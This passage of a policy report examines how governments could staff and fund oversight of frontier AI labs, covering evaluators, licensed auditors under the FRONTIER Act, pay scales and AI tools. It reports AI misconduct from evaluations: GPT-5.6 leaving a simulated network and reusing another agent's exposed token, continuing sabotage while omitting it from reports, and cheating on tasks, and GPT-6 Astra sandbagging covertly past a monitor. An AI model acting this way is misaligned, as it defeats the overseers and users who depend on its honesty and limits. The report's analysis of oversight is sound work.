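Running such tests safely also takes skill. In one of AISI's cyber exercises, GPT-5.6 went beyond the simulated network it was supposed to attack. It reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside internet services. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks its instructions may have contributed, because they did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

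### Models that behave differently when tested

One successful jailbreak is enough to show that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. A model's intentions are harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to hide what it can do.

AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case when the model started the work afresh. When AISI started it partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those cases, it mentioned the sabotage in its private reasoning but left it out of its report to the user. The model showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 3.2 per cent of the fresh runs and 9 per cent of the others, so AISI advised caution about the reassuring results.

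Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of its predecessor. The lower figure is not necessarily better, because the newer model may have noticed the tests less often or may have noticed without writing it down.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6. AISI found that Astra could follow instructions about what to include in that reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent for GPT-5.6. Astra can also do more without writing its reasoning down, which leaves monitors less to read. AISI found that without any written reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for GPT-5.6.

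OpenAI staff then told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the test does not show that it sandbags without being told to.

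The result weakens the case for copying the labs' expertise. OpenAI's researchers know how they trained Astra but still could not reliably detect this behaviour. Hiring some of them would not give an overseer a solution, because nobody has one yet. Progress depends on research into detection, which people outside the labs can also do.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team for this research. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice, which closed in June 2026, AISI asked scientists for hands-on research with language models and the ability to "poke holes in safety claims", but did not require experience at a frontier lab. For engineers, experience with very large models was useful but optional. The team can compare private reasoning from several labs' models.

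### Which expertise does each task need?

Setting rules requires lawyers and people who understand risk, with enough technical knowledge to see how a lab might avoid a rule. Some advice from people who know the latest frontier work also helps. For example, if a rule applies only to models that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and the labs learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the rule will miss them. A few advisers can warn of this, and they don't need to draft the law.

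Running dangerous-capability tests mostly requires testers and specialists in the danger itself, such as virologists. Testers also have to keep inventing harder tests, which the AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it has done for cyberattacks since 2023. Neither running nor inventing these tests requires the ability to train a frontier model.

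Drawing out a model's full ability (elicitation) is more demanding. Part of it is good testing practice. Astra scored 63 per cent on one set of questions about biological threats, below the experts' 80. But it refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90. A competent tester would check for refusals and report both scores.

Test results also depend on which version of a model the tester can access. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write code proving that a software flaw is exploitable, while a version that OpenAI offers to approved security specialists completed 92 per cent. A tester with only the ordinary version would have measured the safeguards and might have mistaken the low score for the limit of the model's ability.

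The hardest part of testing a model is knowing how much more capable further training or better software tools would make it. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound for this reason. Judging how far a model's true ability exceeds that bound requires someone who has recently improved a frontier model and knows how much the usual methods help.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Judging one mostly requires logic, statistics and experience of how tests fail. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. A reviewer should ask how often the monitoring would have caught sandbagging if it had occurred.

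Suppose the reviewer initially put the chance that the model sandbagged at 10 per cent. If monitoring catches such a model 95 per cent of the time and raises no false alarms, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If monitoring catches one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 9.1 per cent. OpenAI's poor results with Astra do not measure Anthropic's monitoring, but they show why a reviewer should ask how often monitoring catches a sandbagging model. Any good statistician can ask that, but it may take someone from a lab to judge the answer.

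METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the result reliable. METR instead used other tests and incident reports from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. Its testers were skilled enough to see that their measurement had failed, but they still needed the lab's information to reach a conclusion.

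Inspecting training is the task that most needs current expertise in frontier AI. Labs keep different records, and there is no standard list of what an inspector should ask for. She has to know which experiments a lab would have run, which shortcuts engineers take under pressure, and whether an explanation is plausible. She also has to check whether the training resembled the tests, because a model can pass a test that its training resembled and still be unsafe in other situations. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after release to clarify how one of its alignment tests related to the training.

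Whoever orders an emergency halt needs legal authority and good advice, and will have very little time. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI whose director could warn the President directly. If a week's halt costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster is above 1 per cent. Testers might only be able to say that the chance is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. A specialist who knows how the model works may be able to narrow that range within hours, so the overseer needs a few such people on call, preferably not employed by the lab in question.

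| Task | Main expertise | Need for frontier-current expertise | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Law, risk analysis and some evaluative competence | Low | A few advisers can say how changing methods would defeat a rule |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Evaluative competence and knowledge of the danger | Low | One success proves the ability exists |
| Drawing out full ability | Evaluative competence and frontier-current expertise | High | Testers have to know what better methods would add |
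| Judging a safety case | Evaluative competence, especially statistics | Moderate | Most flaws are in the argument, but some are in what the lab left out |
| Inspecting training | Frontier-current expertise | Very high | No standard record exists, so inspectors have to know what to ask for |
| Emergency halt | Legal authority, crisis management and evaluative competence | Moderate | Specialists can narrow the range of risk quickly |

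### How many people of each kind?

Stein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. One of their methods applied other regulators' ratios of staff to industry revenue. For a $25 billion AI industry, the medical device ratio gave 100 to 200 people and the aviation ratio gave 600 to 900. Such ratios are a weak guide to AI, as Stein and colleagues partly admit. If the labs' revenue doubled while they released the same number of models, the formula would double the staff for the same work.

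They also asked 11 specialists how many people each kind of test would need. The specialists estimated that within one to three years, if the risks were serious, four kinds of test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month per model. These were attacks by human experts, tests of particular dangerous abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. That adds up to 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an overseer that examined twelve models a year would need 40 to 400 staff for these tests alone. Adding the extremes exaggerates the range, but the specialists were clearly very unsure.

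Later estimates are closer together. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed 80 to 150 technical staff for the enlarged CAISI, costing $67 million to $155 million a year. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal to increase the EU AI Office's safety unit from just over 40 people to 100, and to have 200 for all work on the AI Act. For comparison, it cites METR, which employs 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks.

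None of these estimates separately counts specialists with current frontier knowledge. The table gives a rough staff allocation for an overseer of five labs, excluding ordinary support staff. It assumes a dozen testers for each of four threats, the most that Stein and colleagues expected one threat to need. For each lab, it assumes three safety-case reviewers and one elicitation specialist with a frontier background. The six specialists who inspect training could do the equivalent of METR's recent review of Anthropic at each lab twice a year. The other numbers are guesses.

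| Task | Staff with evaluative or legal expertise | Frontier-current specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | 10 | 1 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 48 | 0 |
| Drawing out full ability | 16 | 5 |
| Judging safety cases | 15 | 3 |
| Inspecting training | 10 | 6 |
| Emergency halt | 6 | On call from the other tasks |
| Total | 105 | 15 |

On this allocation, seven in eight posts do not require someone who has just left a frontier lab. The overseer can recruit for most of those posts among AI engineers in general, whose median US pay of about $228,500 is above the General Schedule cap but below the Federal Reserve Board's maximum for a specialist. A pay-scale exemption would therefore close the pay gap for a typical tester, though it would barely change the gap for senior lab researchers.

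The best testers will cost more than the median, because labs hire them too. But AISI expected to fill most of the posts it advertised, for research on models that hide their behaviour, at salaries of £85,000 to £95,000, far below what a frontier lab pays in London. A new overseer without AISI's other attractions might have to pay more for the same people.

With overhead of $156,200 a person, 105 staff at the Board's $276,400 would cost $45.4 million a year. Adding 15 specialists with current frontier knowledge at $1 million each would cost another $17.3 million, including overhead, for a total of $62.8 million. Paying all 120 people $1 million would cost $138.7 million. The mixed-pay plan fits within the $84 million that the Institute for Progress proposes for CAISI and leaves $21.2 million for computing and support. If the overseer needed 30 specialists in addition to the 105 other staff,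 the total would rise to $80.1 million, leaving $3.9 million.

The fifteen posts would remain hard to fill. Even $1 million is less than Anthropic spends on its average employee, and the specialists' knowledge of the labs would start going out of date as soon as they arrived. If they stayed for two years on average, the overseer would need seven or eight new specialists a year, or one or two from each of the five labs. It could recruit that many people individually, but a lab that persuaded its staff not to join would deprive the overseer of about a fifth of its recruits and most of its current knowledge of that lab.

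## Can outside auditors or AI tools do the work instead?

Instead of hiring all the experts it needs, an overseer could rely on private auditors, whom no public pay scale covers, or have AI systems do part of the testing. Auditors could take over most of the work, but the government would still need perhaps about 30 people of its own to judge them. The pay cap doesn't apply to AI tools either, but using them at the rate OpenAI's researchers do costs more than a specialist's salary.

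### How a licensed auditor would work

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would require the largest AI labs to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to audit AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still relies on IVOs, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

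Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the process would work as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law.
2. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan. It describes its tests, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that a developer has fixed a problem, and its staff's technical qualifications.
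3. The applicant discloses where its money comes from and checks its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
4. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years hires an IVO. It gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems.
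5. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives this opinion too.
6. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has at most 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model.

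The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that misleads the government about its plan, seriously departs from that plan or loses its independence. An IVO also loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The same happens if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer failed to make the fixes the IVO recommended.

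Revocation is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The system therefore depends on officials who can recognise a bad audit before harm occurs.

IVOs would also have more discretion than financial auditors, who check accounts against detailed rules. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to decide whether faster drug research justifies a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, and knowing how to test models does not qualify anyone to make that choice for the public.

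Fathom, an advocacy group, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods, instead of writing one method into law. The Foundation for American Innovation also supports the bill, arguing that it draws on the industry's specialists and greater capacity while Commerce sets the licensing criteria. But if labs choose their own auditors, IVOs may compete by being easy to satisfy as well as by testing well.

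Audits would also start slowly. A developer would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If Commerce used all 180 days to write its rules, the requirement would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. If no applicant could prove its independence, the requirement would never begin.

### Who pays the auditor?

Some labs will have outside auditors long before Congress passes a bill. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House published the deadline on 3 December, which gave the companies four weeks. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until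 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work before those standards exist.

A company with four weeks to find an auditor will probably choose one it already knows. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, though the audit may still be good.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. It separately requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The July text has no such explicit ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to Commerce's rules.

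An auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the lab if the lab decides who gets next year's contract. Suppose three IVOs share five labs. An IVO with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income if one left. A large accounting firm can more easily afford to lose a client because it has so many.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that labs no longer choose their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees, and assign them to audits. An auditor could then report a serious flaw without risking its next job. This goes further than financial auditing, where the PCAOB inspects auditors but companies still choose them.

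The clearinghouse's weak point is that the fee would be voluntary. If five labs paid equal shares and one left after a harsh report, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its fee income and its access to the lab that most needed an audit. A compulsory fee would prevent that, but it would require a law that the labs might oppose.

The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, making private auditors more useful. That is a fair reason not to leave all the testing to an agency, but the clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight. An administration that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments could interfere in who audits whom.

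### Do auditors have the same pay gap?

A private auditor can pay whatever its income allows, and labs can clearly afford auditors on lab salaries. Suppose an IVO assigned 20 people to one lab, paid each the $562,500 that a senior engineer earns at Anthropic, and had the same overhead per person as CAISI. The audit would cost about $14.4 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic spends on its own staff.

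An outside auditor that matches a lab's cash pay still has to compete with the lab's shares. A non-profit has no shares to offer, and a commercial auditor's shares are unlikely to grow as fast as a frontier lab's. Auditors who held shares in the labs they audit would have the same conflict of interest as officials who held those shares. Outside auditors are not bound by the legal limit on government pay, but they recruit from the same small group of people as the labs and the government.

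*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, gives an idea of how small that group is. It recommends a stronger system of outside evaluation in California. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another the California Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

The best-known private evaluators are also smaller than Britain's AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff. METR has about 30 employees. Its recent review of Anthropic covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research, while an IVO would have to assess all the catastrophic risks the bill covers, all year round. Other evaluators, such as Apollo Research, add some capacity, but the private sector does not have many experts to spare.

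Splitting the work among several auditors also uses more of these experts. A single overseer can build one set of cyberattack tests and run it on every lab's models, while three competing IVOs might each build their own. The bill would let IVOs subcontract to specialists, so they could share a team of virologists, for example, but then they would no longer be independent checks on each other's biology tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

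### Government evaluators inside the labs

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would take that public route by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, Hashim and colleagues report. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any models that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

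Working inside a lab would help evaluators keep their knowledge current, because they could talk to its engineers every day. The lab could also recruit them more easily, because its managers could see which evaluators were best. Moving evaluators between labs every year or two would limit how close they grew to one company, though they would lose some of what they had learned with each move.

The plan also needs the kind of employees that governments have found hard to hire. Ten evaluators at each of five labs would be 50 people, but CAISI's present budget pays for at most 42 at the General Schedule cap. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would leave some time for recruitment, but the Department of Homeland Security took seven years to start using its special pay system.

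### How many officials would it take to judge the auditors?

Private auditing still leaves the government with technical decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide whether an applicant's tests were good enough and when progress in AI had made them obsolete. They could order a further assessment of an auditor's findings, but they would need to know which findings looked doubtful. Before suspending a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to give the factual basis in writing, possibly within days of an IVO's warning.

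A licence alone does not guarantee good work, since PCAOB inspectors still find serious failings in many financial audits. The PCAOB has more than 800 employees, but an AI overseer might need a much smaller staff because there are far fewer AI companies to audit.

The table gives a rough estimate for five labs, each with two audit reports a year. The estimate is based on everyone working 45 weeks a year and leaves out ordinary support staff.

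| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading audit reports | Three reviewers spend six weeks on each report | 4 |
| Repeating the most important tests | Four testers spend nine weeks on each report | 8 |
| Licensing and inspecting auditors | A guess, including lawyers | 6 |
| Writing and updating rules | A guess | 4 |
| Handling urgent warnings | Two specialists each for cyberattacks, weapons such as viruses, and loss of control | 6 |
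| Keeping up with the labs' methods | One specialist with a frontier background for each lab | 5 |
| Total | | 33 |

An overseer that did all the testing itself would need about 120 people, on the earlier estimate. Using outside auditors would reduce the public staff by almost three-quarters, to 33. If 28 of them earned the Board's $276,400 and the five frontier specialists earned $1 million each, the staff would cost $17.9 million a year with overhead. That is more than CAISI's current $15 million but within the $20 million that a House bill would authorise.

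The number could fall to the mid-twenties if officials had a second IVO repeat most of the tests, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. Cutting the testers altogether would be risky, because officials who never test a model themselves would gradually lose the ability to recognise a poor test. When two auditors disagreed, they would have to trust one without being able to check who was right.

The July bill did little to provide even this small staff. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the same complaint. Labs would pay fees to register with the Under Secretary, but the fees would cover only the cost of registration, not the cost of supervising auditors. None of the nine sections in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the implementing office's budget.

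### What can AI systems do for an overseer?

OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have also found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. An overseer could use such systems to run its standard tests on each new model, search the records for signs of cheating, review its testing code, and compare the model it tested with the version the lab released.

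A success rate of 46 per cent is useful when a person can check the result quickly. If an agent reports that it has broken a model's safeguards, a tester can repeat the attack and see whether it works. The agent can also try again after a failure. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. But if the agent fails because it does not generate the right method, all five attempts may fail.

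An agent's report that it found nothing is much harder to use than a report of a flaw. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had spent heavily on computing to search for them. AISI had an advantage because it could see the safeguards, but the result still suggests that a large computing budget cannot replace testers with good ideas.

AI systems may also misbehave while they work for the overseer, as GPT-5.6 did when it left the simulated network in AISI's exercise. Staff who use agents for testing therefore need to know how to confine them and check their work, a skill close to the one they already need for testing models.

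### One salary against a year of AI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is more than twice the Board's maximum salary for a specialist and slightly more than a senior engineer earns at Anthropic, including shares.

Pay scales don't limit what an agency can spend on AI. An agency that cannot legally pay a tester more than $197,200 could spend $600,000 on AI for her to use, if it had the money. The next table shows how much more work she would have to do with the AI to justify its cost, again assuming $156,200 of overhead per person.

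| Salary | Yearly cost without AI | Yearly cost with AI | Output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (General Schedule cap) | $353,400 | $953,400 | 2.7 times as much |
| $276,400 (Federal Reserve Board) | $432,600 | $1,032,600 | 2.4 times as much |
| $1,000,000 | $1,156,200 | $1,756,200 | 1.5 times as much |

If AI raises everyone's output by the same proportion, an overseer should give the most AI to its best-paid specialists. Paying for AI may also be worthwhile below the break-even point when the overseer needs another specialist but nobody suitable will take the job.

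Using AI on this scale would quickly use up a small budget. CAISI's $15 million would pay for 34 people at the Board's maximum salary without AI, but only 14 if each of them also used AI at this rate. The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan for CAISI includes less than $6 million for computing, enough for fewer than ten people using AI at OpenAI's rate.

Overseers may not need that much AI. A researcher who trains models can run many agents all day, while someone who reviews a safety case may need them for only a few hours. An overseer might also negotiate a discount. At $240 a day, a tenth of OpenAI's figure, a year of AI would cost $60,000, and a specialist on the Board's pay would need to do only 14 per cent more work to justify that expense.

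### Checking the labs with their own tools

Most of the strongest AI tools come from the companies the overseer supervises. If 120 staff used AI at OpenAI's rate, the overseer would pay $72 million a year, mostly to those companies. That sum would hardly influence a lab with billions in revenue, but the overseer could become dependent on a supplier that could raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it. The supplier might also see the overseer's hidden test questions. The overseer could avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own computers, but that model would usually be less capable.

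An AI tool may also share faults with the model it is checking. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If they always miss the same problems, 20 per cent still get past. Models trained on similar data with similar methods will probably fall somewhere in between. Using tools from different labs would help, as would having people check a random sample of the cases the tools passed.

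Labs also use stronger models internally than they sell, so an overseer with only public tools could be examining a new model with an older, weaker one. A weaker tool can still confirm that an attack works or find a missing file, but it may fail to detect that a stronger model is hiding what it can do. Even OpenAI's own monitor missed most of the deliberate errors that GPT-6 Astra made when told to avoid detection.

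A law could require labs to let the overseer use their newest internal models as tools. To avoid having a model check itself, the overseer would want one lab's model to test another's. But the lab whose model does the testing might then see records of its rival's unreleased model on its own servers. Running the testing model on government computers would prevent that, but its lab would have to hand over a copy of the model, which is probably what it guards most closely.
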